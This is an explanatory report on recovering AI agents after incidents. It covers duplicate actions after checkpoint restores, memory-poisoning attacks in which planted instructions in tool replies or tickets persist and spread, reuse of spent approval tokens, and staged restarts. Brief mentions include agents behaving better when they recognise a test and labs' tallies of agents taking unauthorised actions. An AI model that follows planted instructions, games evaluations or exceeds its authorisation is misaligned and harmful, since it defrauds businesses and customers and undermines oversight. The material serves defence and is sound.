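This problem is much older than AI agents. When one computer in a group fails, the others may also have to return to an earlier state so that their records agree, but they can't take back output that has already left the system, such as cash from an ATM. Engineers call this the output commit problem. A system must avoid releasing output and then returning to a state that has no record of it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) traces agents' repeated payments to this problem and cites work on it from 1985.

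A crash between taking an action and saving a record of it can cause harm whichever step comes first. If the agent pays a customer and then saves "paid", a crash between the two steps leads to a second payment. If it saves "paid" first, the customer never gets the money. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders in 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, forcing a failure between the two steps each time. After recovery, the agent repeated or skipped the action in 90 workflows when it acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Because the failures were forced, these figures don't measure how often such crashes happen.

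The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a server recognise a repeated request:

1. A program creates a key and saves it with the request.
2. It sends both to the payment service.
3. The service makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the program sends the same request and key again. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying twice.

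Keys work well when the server supports them. When confirmations were lost in Sah and colleagues' tests, repeating the call duplicated the effect in 53% of runs. Three of the 12 services recognised keys, which prevented every duplicate there. When the researchers later added support to all 12 and tested two commercial models, the duplicates disappeared, and the agents recovered in 97% of the runs they could normally complete, compared with 33% when only some services supported keys. But the tests covered only repeated calls within a run, not restoring an agent from a checkpoint.

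### When the model writes the request again

A conventional program can resend its saved request. A restored agent may have lost that request, so its model writes a new one, possibly with different wording. Even if the model is set to always pick the most likely text, tiny rounding differences in the processors can change the output. If the model also makes up the key that the payment service uses to recognize repeated requests, the second request gets a new key and the service treats it as a new payment.

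In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank completes the transfer. A faulty reply from a service that Bob controls then crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again under a new reference number. Bob receives $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers. Each further crash and restore could add another $500.

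The researchers tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code software running on the model Qwen3-32B. The simulated bank used reference numbers to detect duplicates. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten trials without one did. This is strong evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if restores caused duplicates only 74% of the time, about one in 20 such series would still show ten out of ten. The researchers also chose the most dangerous moment for the checkpoint, just before the irreversible action.

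A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In a second experiment, the agent received a token that authorised one action, used it, and was then restored to a checkpoint at which it still held the token. When the server checked only whether the token was genuine, it accepted the token again in both trials. When the server kept a record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. This simple defence works because the record is kept outside the agent, so a restore doesn't affect it. A clerk's approval of a refund needs the same kind of record, as well as the limits on amount and recipient described earlier.

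Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build a harness. They found at least 45 reports of unwanted effects from tool calls, spread across all 12 frameworks, including repeated emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The survey shows that the problem is widespread, but the reports come largely from user forums and bug trackers, and some concern calls that ran twice without any restore.

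### Return the recorded result or start a new branch

To prevent both kinds of harm, Zheng and colleagues propose placing a component called ACRFence between the agent and its tools. It would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small LLM would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers, and looking at those that show the purpose, such as the amount and recipient. ACRFence would then apply one of three rules:

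- **The request has the same purpose as an earlier one.** The agent gets the recorded result, and nothing happens a second time.
- **The request differs in purpose.** ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier action. To continue, the agent must explicitly start a new branch, meaning a separate line of work with its own label.
- **The request reuses a spent approval.** ACRFence warns the agent before the call goes out.

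The middle rule allows for cases where people restore an agent because they want it to do something different. Zheng and colleagues tested only the attacks, not an implementation of ACRFence, although a later comparison by Wang and colleagues lists it as a prototype. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it.

For a narrow job like refunds, the retailer can avoid relying on an LLM's judgement. The harness can build the key from the facts that define a refund:

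*key = "refund" + order number + item number*

The same item now always gives the same key, whatever wording the model uses. Sah and colleagues' keys were less suitable here because they depended on all the details of a call. A changed word would have produced a new key, and two genuine actions with identical details would have shared one. The payment service should also refuse a repeated key if the amount has changed.

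The retailer's refund policy already gives similar protection by blocking a refund if the payment service shows an earlier one for the same item. Two requests made at almost the same moment could still both pass if each check finishes before either payment appears. A database rule that permits only one refund per item would prevent this. In one of Sah and colleagues' workflows, a similar rule stopped a database from applying the same change twice, even without a key.

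An email has no such natural identity, because a customer may properly receive several about one order. The harness can instead save the exact message and its key before sending, in a log that a restore does not overwrite. It should mark the entry "about to send" instead of "sent", so that after a crash staff know they still have to find out whether the email was sent.

### Other ways a restored agent can go wrong

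Repeated actions are one of five failures that Wu and colleagues identified in August 2026. They ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they picked a checkpoint at random, restored it with the framework's own method and looked for harmful differences. A run could have several failures. The examples in the table apply their categories to the refund agent.

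| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | It restores the context but not the memory notes, which now contain later entries | 67.2% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The context records a finished check of a file, but the file dates from before the check | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A customer's payout account is no longer the one the agent verified | 11.4% |
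| The agent decides differently the second time | It pays a claim that it had refused | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of an action whose effect remains | It pays the same refund again | 2.3% |

The two highest figures may overstate the danger, because Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could make the task fail or alter its outcome, which includes many ordinary errors. The 2.3% figure is probably too low for a business like the retailer, because most of the test tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few had lasting effects on outside services.

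The researchers also turned 30 of the failures into attacks, and all 30 worked, assuming the attacker could supply some of the agent's instructions. In separate demonstrations, a restored agent released malicious code as if it had been checked, forwarded mail from the wrong mailbox, and made two payments under one approval. None of these cases required tampering with a checkpoint.

A more complete checkpoint helps with the first two failures. Wu and colleagues found neither in E2B, a service that saves a virtual computer's files and memory together. The other three failures remained possible because no snapshot of the agent's computer includes the bank's records.

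Restoring an agent repeatedly is a particular risk because it may decide differently each time. Suppose it wrongly approves a doubtful claim 10% of the time. If two restores give it three independent attempts at the same claim, the chance of at least one wrong approval rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³). The harness should therefore save refusals as reliably as payments and not let the agent decide a claim again without a reason.

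Saved text can also mean something different after a restore. In the agents' records, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references whose meaning depended on the time or surroundings, and "now" was the most common. A note that a return is "within 30 days as of now" may be false when the agent reads it after a restore, but a note with the actual date stays accurate.

### What frameworks promise about resuming

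Changes in the model's wording cannot explain every duplicate. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks, mostly with fixed programs and no LLM. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run continues without repeating completed work, but in the tests it repeated completed actions. LangGraph avoided repeats after a planned pause but repeated recorded work after a crash. No two frameworks behaved alike, so moving an agent from one to another could introduce duplicates even if nothing else changes.

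Khan, an independent researcher, sets out six properties that a framework should guarantee: a run continues from its last saved point, each effect happens at most once, each new branch follows the decision given for it, the framework refuses to save invalid data, each paused request accepts only one answer, and identical records lead to identical recovery decisions. He used software to check that a simple model of a framework can satisfy all six together.

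The fifth property failed when several processes tried to resume the same paused run. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the action, so five processes could make five payments. The same happened in all ten repetitions with processes on two separate machines. Khan's fix makes each process claim the answer in a shared database first, so that only one continues. An operator who restarts an agent by hand while the harness is restarting it automatically could cause the same problem.

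Khan also proves a limit on what a server can work out by itself. Suppose it has received an approval and made the payment, and an identical approval then arrives. This may be an accidental repeat, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which should lead to another payment. If nothing in the message distinguishes the two, the server has to respond to both in the same way. Let *q* be the probability that it pays again:

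*chance of error on a repeat + chance of error on a new branch = q + (1 − q) = 1*

So the server will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, and even a smarter server or an LLM can't do better. The request has to include a marker that identifies a new branch. Without one, the retailer should treat an identical request as a repeat, because a missing refund is easier to correct than a double one.

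Readers can check this proof on paper, but they can't yet easily repeat the framework tests because Khan has not published his test software. He offers reviewers access on request. He does not claim to know how common the failures are in practice.

### When later work depends on the restored step

When only one part of a task has gone wrong, restoring that part alone would save time. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a scheduling agent that first finds possible meeting times and then sends invitations. If the first step turns out to have used an outdated calendar, the software can go back and repeat it. But the invitations have already gone out, and they may name a time that isn't on the new list of possible times.

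DART checks whether completed later work has used the result of the faulty step and, if so, does not restore that step alone. It also does not roll back past an effect that its rules treat as irreversible. In tests in three areas of work, DART recovered correctly in every case where later work depended on the faulty step. LangGraph's built-in restore failed in the decisive case of this kind. A wider check in five areas found no unsafe restores that DART had allowed.

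When DART refuses, it runs the whole task again, which Yang and colleagues call safe but wasteful. Rerunning is safe only if the repeated steps have no lasting effects or something else prevents duplicates. Repeating the scheduling task could send everyone a second invitation, and handling a ticket again could pay a second refund.

DART also needs people to define the steps and their effects in advance, and it responds only to visible failures, such as an error message or a timeout. Like a saga, it would therefore miss most of the refund agent's mistakes. *AgentRewind* (2026), which presents a competing system, adds that DART's dependence on explicit steps makes it less suitable for open-ended agents.

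### Ask the service before trying again

After a restore, calls that received no reply are the hardest to handle. In a November 2026 diagram, Wang and colleagues show that an agent that simply retries may repeat a payment that had already gone through, while one that first checks with the service can wait until the outcome is confirmed. They consider a retry safe only if there is evidence that the action didn't happen, if repeating it is harmless, or if the server can recognise a duplicate.

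The diagram is not an experiment, but Sah and colleagues measured a similar contrast with two commercial models on four workflows:

| When the fault struck | Recovery after simply retrying | Recovery after checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the action | 0% | 26% |
| After the action, with the confirmation lost | 43% | 75% |

Checking first helped most when the action had succeeded and only its confirmation was missing. It helped almost as much with half-finished actions, but about three-quarters of those attempts still failed. The agents recovered in only one of the four workflows, where they could see which part was complete and had a way to finish the rest. In the others, the service did not show the unfinished part or the agent could not repair it. The checking method was added after the main study, and four workflows are a small sample,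 so the exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere.

A query may return "no such payment" because the payment request is still in a queue. The retailer should search by order and item, since the restored agent may no longer have the reference number it used.

### A procedure for restoring the agent

These findings suggest four steps, each supported by the studies, though none tested the whole procedure. Suppose the refund agent saved a checkpoint at 14:00 and crashed at 14:12. At its normal pace, it handled ten tickets in those 12 minutes and issued six refunds, totaling about $240. If the harness takes its list of open tickets from the checkpoint, a restore without precautions could repeat all six refunds.

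1. **List the effects already released.** While the agent is still stopped, staff collect every payment, email and record change since 14:00 from the services that carried them out. The list should include any compensating actions, so that a refund the retailer has taken back doesn't look like one the customer still has.
2. **Cancel the tokens the agent held.** Staff revoke every token and unused approval in the checkpoint at its issuer, and make sure that no other copy of the agent is running or about to resume. The restored agent gets new credentials.
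3. **Query the uncertain calls.** The harness has confirmations for five of the six refunds. Staff ask the payment service about the sixth and record it as paid, not paid or unknown. They cancel a request that is still in a queue or wait until it finishes.
4. **Resume with the list in place.** The enforcement points compare each new request with the list before anything leaves the retailer's systems.

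In the last step, ordinary software can apply a short rule:

```
For each action the restored agent requests:
  If its outcome is unknown,
    hold it for a clerk.
  If the list shows it as done,
    return the recorded result.
  Otherwise,
    check it against the current policy and facts.
```

The software identifies each refund by its order and item numbers, so it can return the recorded results of the five confirmed refunds even if the model describes them differently. The check against current facts detects changes in the outside world, such as a new payout account. Staff who want the agent to repeat a listed action must mark it as a new branch and get a new approval.

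The retailer could also avoid most of this work by not restoring half-finished tickets. A clerk could use the payment service's records to finish the ticket that the crash interrupted, and the agent could start the next one in a new session. This would take the clerk a few minutes, because each ticket is short. An agent that has spent two days on one task would lose much more work by starting again, so it needs the full procedure.

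## Cleaning, testing and restarting the agent

A restored agent that never repeats a payment may still have the fault that caused the incident. When ordinary software fails, engineers usually go back to the last version that worked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly advise developers to build in a way to return to "known-good agent behaviours". This is hard because an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads as well as on its software.

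Suppose the refund agent's 120 wrong refunds came from a false note in its persistent memory: "The warehouse no longer scans returns, so refund without a scan." The code, settings and model are the same as last month, so reinstalling them would not remove the note. Restoring the agent to a date when it worked well may not help either, because the note could have been there for weeks before a customer asked about an unscanned return.

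### Finding the fault

The retailer can check the possible causes in order, starting with those that need only a comparison of records:

| Possible fault | How to check | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen credentials | Look for requests that the services received but the harness never sent | Revoke and replace the credentials |
| 2. Software, settings or model version | Compare them with the versions that staff approved | Reinstall the approved versions |
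| 3. A tool description | Compare the current text with the approved copy | Restore the text or remove the tool |
| 4. A ticket or document | Read the agent's context just before the first wrong action | Remove the text everywhere and close the route it came by |
| 5. A memory note | Read the notes in the same context and trace where they came from | Remove the note and whatever derives from it |
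| 6. The model's ordinary behaviour | Rerun the task with everything above clean and see whether the fault remains | Tighten the policy, reduce the agent's access, rewrite its instructions or change the model |

A tool description is the text that tells the model what a tool does and when to use it. If another company runs the tool, that company can change the text without any action by the retailer. The second and third checks also need a baseline for comparison. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's workshop stressed detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents and outside components.

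Reading the agent's context may leave several possible causes. Staff can then rerun the recorded tickets on copies of the agent with imitation tools, removing one possible cause at a time. If 14 of 20 copies pay without a scan when they have the note, and none of 20 do so without it, the note is almost certainly part of the cause. This works well for a frequent fault, but a rare one would need hundreds of reruns with the possible cause and hundreds without it.

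The note may also be only part of the cause. If the agent wrote it after reading a planted ticket that is still in the queue, the agent may write the note again an hour after staff delete it. The agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in the whole system instead of stopping at the first faulty component. Using it, the retailer would probably also find that it has no policy that checks for a scan.

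If the sixth check is the one that succeeds, there is no good version to restore, because the agent was always capable of the mistake. Only a change to its model, instructions or permissions will help.

### How one bad memory entry spreads

A false note in the agent's memory does more damage than a false ticket because the agent rereads it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that a planted memory can influence an assistant after the text that planted it is gone, so an investigator who searches only current documents may find nothing.

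In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed such entries through 155 series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted one instruction in one tool's reply, then let the agent continue its ordinary work, saving to memory after each task and reading from it before the next. They distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves a later entry that has picked up the instruction.

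The refund agent could read the false note, refund 12 customers whose returns had not been scanned, and then write a new note: "Refunded 12 unscanned returns today, as usual." Deleting the first note would leave the second, which is more convincing because it looks like a record of past experience.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems, and all were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a memory system carefully, but can't remove it that way.

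Other experiments from 2026 also show that the problem is widespread. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted entries corrupted the behaviour of ten undefended agents in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents were 91% to 97% accurate without an attack, so good everyday performance is weak evidence that an agent can resist one. Entries from other agents or from tools did more harm than those from users. If several of the retailer's agents share a memory, staff have to check all of those agents.

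*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and found that every class of attack could influence a later session without further action by the attacker. Hermes was much more vulnerable, partly because it automatically loads its memory into the standing instructions when a session starts. A session that is already running keeps its old copy of the memory, so staff cleaning the agent have to end that session as well as correct the stored notes.

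These rates come from attacks that researchers designed to succeed, so they don't show how often a business will find a poisoned note. The experiments also leave out notes that the agent got wrong by accident, which can spread in the same way.

### Removing an entry and what derives from it

To remove a bad note completely, staff need to know which later notes depend on it. The memory can record an origin for each entry: who wrote it, when, from which ticket or document, and which earlier entries the agent was using at the time. Once staff have saved a copy as evidence, a short program can find the rest:

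```
Mark the bad entry.
Repeat until nothing new is marked:
  Mark every entry that used a marked entry.
Hide all marked entries from the agent.
Put them on a clerk's list.
```

A signature proves who wrote a memory entry, but the entry's content can still come from an attacker. *MemLineage* (2026) describes an attacker who places harmless-looking pieces of content in several outside sources and waits for the agent to combine them. The agent then saves the result under its own name, so the signature is genuine. *MemLineage* therefore gives every entry a protected record of what it came from.

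Tracing is almost useless for the refund agent because it rereads all its notes with every ticket. Suppose it wrote 60 notes after the false one. The false note was in its context each time, so all 60 are suspect. If the harness retrieved only the few notes relevant to each ticket, only a dozen might be suspect. An operator who wants to be able to clean an agent's memory should therefore limit how much of it the agent reads at once.

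*Forget to Improve* (2026) measured how much it helps to record where an agent's memory entries came from. The memory scored each entry partly by its origin and gave low-scoring entries less priority in searches. Planted instructions succeeded about 80% of the time without this scoring and never with it, whether the attacker planted two entries or fifteen. When the attacker could forge the origin, success rose to 30% with fifteen entries. These results are limited because the attack had to enter by exactly the route that the scoring guarded, and the models were small. The experiment also covered bad entries that were already in the memory. Their presence fell to a fifth within three rounds, while genuine entries stayed.

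*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how well a memory can recover after it has been poisoned, and found that records of where entries came from helped most. Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the memory format he recommends, so the result needs independent confirmation. It is plausible, though, because an entry such as "Refund without a scan" reads like any ordinary sentence, and only its origin shows that a stranger supplied it.

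A record of where an entry came from is less useful when the entry mixes true and false information. A note might read, "Order 7731 arrived broken; no scan needed, as the warehouse has stopped scanning." Only the first half is worth keeping. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) identifies this mixing as a main obstacle to selective removal. A person may have to rewrite such entries.

Deleting an entry from the main store may leave copies elsewhere. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can return from summaries, search indexes and copies passed to other systems. Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring the entry back. Some software makes thorough removal difficult. According to Munirathinam, the memory framework Cognee doesn't expose the internal labels that an outside program would need to delete a single record.

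Staff can test the cleanup by comparing the cleaned agent with a copy that never had the bad note. If the cleaned agent pays without a scan more often than the copy does, some effect of the note remains. The survey describes a benchmark that uses this comparison and also checks whether the deleted information comes back in a later session.

### When wiping everything is better

Wiping the memory is the safer choice if the system recorded no origins, if nobody knows when the first bad entry arrived, or if the notes are easy to replace. The refund agent's notes probably are, since the facts about customers and orders are in the retailer's databases. A clerk who needs three minutes per note could review the 60 suspects for $90. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the clerk misses one and it causes another $9,600 of wrong refunds:

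*expected cost of selective cleaning = $90 + 0.05 × $9,600 = $570*

If staff can rewrite an agent's notes from scratch for $200, they should wipe its memory. This reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant that has followed a research project for a year, because nobody could reconstruct what it has learned.

An empty memory can also leave the agent more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an attack succeeded in about 53% of baseline trials on a Llama model but in none when the agent had accumulated correct examples, even though it still accepted the planted entries. Correct notes apparently give the agent a pattern to follow. Before the agent reads its first ticket, the retailer should therefore refill its memory with notes that staff have checked.

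### What should survive a rewind

An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat its mistake if it remembers nothing, but letting it keep all its memories may preserve the false belief that caused the mistake. Two systems from 2026 try to avoid both problems.

*AgentRewind*, published in August, describes software that saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a summary of the failed attempt, including ideas that turned out to be wrong and alternatives to try. The software restores the context and files from that point, adds the summary and lets the agent continue. It takes earlier tool results from a log, so the steps before that point don't run again. It can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as a request to another company's service.

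The researchers tested *AgentRewind* on 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them by carrying on after each failure. *AgentRewind* did better than carrying on with both models compared, and also better than restarting from scratch with notes on earlier attempts. Going back part of the way seems to preserve useful work that a full restart throws away.

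*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) looks more closely at what the summary may contain. A statement such as "the file is in the new folder" was true during the failed attempt but may be false after the rewind. The paper's system keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out every claim about the current state, which the agent has to take from the restored checkpoint. If an observation depended on an action that the rewind undid, the agent should treat it as history and check again. The system improved average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks.

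After a rewind, the refund agent could keep "the payment service rejects refunds without an order number" but should not keep "this customer's payout account is verified."

Both systems are designed to complete more tasks, and neither test included an attacker. In both, a language model writes the lessons. If the failed attempt contained a planted instruction, the model might summarise it as a discovery, such as "Refunds don't need a scan." The rewind would remove the planted text but keep its effect. Yu and colleagues' rule about current state wouldn't catch this, because the sentence looks like general knowledge about the environment. After a security incident, a member of staff should write the lesson from the evidence, without copying text that came from outside.

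### Key Practice 7

Key Practice 7 in the US agencies' document covers recovery and tells operators to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes. In the National Law Review's account, it comes to this:

- **Rebuild from verified baselines.** These are trusted copies of the model's weights, the harness code, the software images and the tool configurations.
- **Fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited.**
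- **Check every safeguard.** Monitors, logs, lists of permitted network addresses, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all have to work before the restart.
- **Show that the new controls would have caught the incident,** for example by replaying it.
- **Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains,** and prepare an after-action report.

Under this practice, recovery from an incident during a model's training should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour that led to the incident or making later misbehaviour harder to detect.

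The list of baselines omits persistent memory. This may matter little for a test agent that the operator discards after each run, but a deployed agent rebuilt from these four items could load its old notes and fail again. The retailer should add the agent's memory and standing instructions to the list.

Staff have to trigger a safeguard to test it. They can have a test agent open a decoy customer record to see whether the alarm goes off, request a $201 refund, and try to write to a forbidden address. They can also switch off the monitor to see whether the harness pauses the agent. They should time the shutdown too, because the agent can make 20 more calls for every minute it keeps running.

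Staff can replay the 600 recorded calls against the enforcement points, with imitation services behind them, to see which ones the new policy blocks. This test needs no AI model, and one pass is enough because a fixed policy gives the same result each time. It shows only whether the controls would have stopped those particular calls. A replay can also test whether the agent would still attempt them, but that takes many runs.

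According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want a restart only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The retailer might record that the agent can still refund worn goods that the policy accepts, and name the manager who agreed to this.

### How many clean replays are enough

Suppose staff clean the memory, rerun the original ticket 60 times and see no wrong refund. If the fault occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs is:

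*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 60 runs, this gives 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the fault rate | Wrong refunds per 1,200 such tickets, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 58 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 12 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

Sixty clean replays are compatible with 58 wrong refunds in every 1,200 similar tickets. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the replays can't show that. If the model costs five cents per ticket, nearly 3,000 runs cost about $150, which is little compared with the first incident. If a run fails and staff change the agent, they have to start counting again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

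The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble live use, but neither is certain. Sixty runs of the same ticket test only the variation in the model's choices, so staff should also vary the wording, the customer and the amount. A fault that builds up through memory may appear only after a series of tickets. Yang and colleagues used series of up to 60 tasks for this reason. A replay of such a fault has to include the whole series.

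Imitation tools also never behave exactly like the real ones, and a future attacker won't send the same ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that results of agent evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. An agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. More replays can't remove these doubts, so the last part of the test has to happen in live use, with limits on the damage the agent can do.

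### Restarting with fewer permissions

The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and reducing them again if it fails. They give this advice for a first deployment, but it suits a restart equally well. The refund agent could get its permissions back in this order:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the current ticket and its sender's record, and propose a decision | Carry out the decisions they agree with |
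| 2 | Also correct records, except email addresses and payout accounts | Check a sample of changes |
| 3 | Also issue refunds of up to $50, after an hour's delay | Approve larger refunds |
| 4 | Also email the sender of the ticket, after a ten-minute delay | Check a sample before it leaves |
| 5 | Also write to memory | Approve each note |

The retailer restores the agent's reversible actions first, then refunds, then emails. It restores memory writes last, even though a note is easy to delete, because writing to memory is the only action that can spread a fault from one ticket to thousands of others. Munirathinam found no existing memory framework that shows a person each proposed change and waits for approval, so the retailer may have to build this step itself.

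The replay calculation can also set the length of each stage, counting only tickets that could trigger the fault. At 50 tickets an hour, the agent would handle 299 such tickets in six hours if every ticket qualified. If only one ticket in 20 concerns an unscanned return, reaching 299 takes nearly 6,000 tickets, or about five days, so a retailer learns very little from one quiet afternoon before moving to the next stage.

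If the problem recurs, the agent should automatically go back at least one stage. The retailer doesn't have to reach the last stage. If the agent handles tickets well for a month without writing to memory, it may not need that permission.

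## Dividing responsibility, notifying those affected and rehearsing

The retailer can stop, repair and restart the refund agent by itself, but it may need other companies' help to explain what went wrong. It rents the agent's model from a developer, and the incident may have harmed people whose bank statements and mailboxes the retailer can't see.

### Who holds which records

| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
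|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Reasoning records, the exact model version, results of its own tests | What a tool call changed in the deployer's systems |
| Deployer | Logs of logins, tokens, policy decisions, databases and services | The model's full reasoning, and changes that the developer made to the model |
| Affected outsider | Logs of its own systems or, for a customer, only emails and bank statements | Which agent acted, who ran it and why |

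A Mitiga executive points out in TechRadar that a laboratory can see what its agent requested, but only the business that received the requests can see their effects. Suppose the refund agent replaces a customer's payout account and sends $200 to a stranger. The developer may have the reasoning behind the request, the retailer has the record of the payment, and only the customer knows that a bill payment then bounced because the money never arrived.

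Each party can also take a step that the others can't. The developer can withdraw a faulty model version, the retailer can stop its agent, and an outsider can close its own systems to the agent. No official text yet settles who must do what, so for now companies have to divide responsibilities by contract. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among its topics for future work.

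### What contracts must settle in advance

**Access to records.** The retailer needs the right to obtain the developer's records of the retailer's sessions, including the exact model version, within a fixed time such as one day. It also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion while it waits. A developer may refuse to hand over reasoning records because they reveal how its model works. The retailer can accept that if its harness keeps every prompt and reply, but it can't determine later which model version ran if nobody recorded it.

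**Notice periods.** Many contracts between businesses require notice of a breach within 24 to 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response*. That is reasonable for a breach that has ended but too slow for a fault that is still doing damage. Suppose the developer learns that a model version issues wrong refunds and waits 24 hours to tell the retailer, whose own alarms have missed the problem. Under the threat model's original limits, the worst loss is:

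*24 × ($24,000 + $1,800) + $200,000 = $819,200*

The contract should therefore require the developer to give a warning within an hour if a fault may still be active, and a fuller account later. The hour should start when the developer first has reason to suspect a problem. If it started only when the investigation ended, the developer could take weeks and still meet the deadline.

**The right to stop the agent.** If a vendor hosts the agent, the retailer should be able to pause it at any hour without the vendor's consent, preferably with a switch it controls rather than by calling the vendor. The contract should also cover the possibility that the developer withdraws a model and leaves the retailer's clerks to handle 50 tickets an hour.

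*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, published in the National Law Review, recommends reviewing the contract terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity, which decides who pays for the damage. It also advises having lawyers direct the investigation where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the investigation's reports from disclosure in court. This could conflict with the duty to inform victims. The retailer can reduce the conflict by keeping a factual timeline that it can share, separate from its lawyers' analysis.

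None of this protects outsiders. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no contract with the agent's user or its developer. People in that position depend on the law and on what operators choose to tell them.

### Key Practices 8 to 10

Under Key Practice 8, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it used only as a route to another target. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. A transcript is probably the most useful thing an outsider can get, because it may show what the agent was looking for and where else it went.

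Under Key Practice 9, which covers government, operators first meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. National Law Review says these voluntary reports should focus on what unsanctioned actions the agent took and why, not only on which systems it compromised. The Vanguard USA says that under Key Practice 10, operators share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

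The Mitiga executive's complaint that the practices overlook victims applies to many incidents. By his count, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of these reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is probably over 80.

His complaint is only partly justified. Key Practice 8 is meant to help victims, and NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to create channels through which affected third parties can report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't insist on a notice or a transcript, and they offer guidance for operators, not for victims. The executive fills some of that gap by advising potential victims to make sure a laboratory can find the right contact, and to report an agent's intrusion like any other, to CISA, the police, sector groups and the platforms the agent abused.

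### How long companies take to disclose

Manifold's ledger covers 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. Only 24% of the reports fully disclosed the root cause. IT Brew reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 12% of the disclosures (about seven) gave the exact model and version.

If an incident were disclosed after the median delay, an outsider that keeps its logs for 90 days would have 20 days left to save them. Some victims may have received a private warning before the public disclosure, which could have given them more time.

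Manifold sells AI security products and benefits if disclosure looks poor. Its ledger also omits incidents that companies never disclosed or hadn't yet disclosed, which probably makes the median too short. For example, a September incident could enter an October ledger only if the company disclosed it within weeks. The shares for root cause and model version are less affected by timing, but they also exclude companies that published nothing and so gave neither detail.

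A common format would make omissions easier to spot. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggests CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, as an imperfect model. Technology Policy Institute (2026), which summarised companies' comments to NIST on securing agents, reports similar proposals from Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network. A CVE-style entry would work well for a flaw in a harness that many businesses use, but less well for an agent that misread one retailer's returns policy, because other businesses would have no fix to install.

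### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. It has little practical effect yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the article probably won't cover the refund agent, because the Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing but not refunds. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

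Older European laws matter more to most deployers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people concerned. The European Commission has proposed extending the 72-hour deadline, so companies should check the current one. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Both laws can apply even when there is no attacker. The GDPR expressly includes accidental loss and alteration, so an agent that wipes customer records with valid credentials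 can trigger it.

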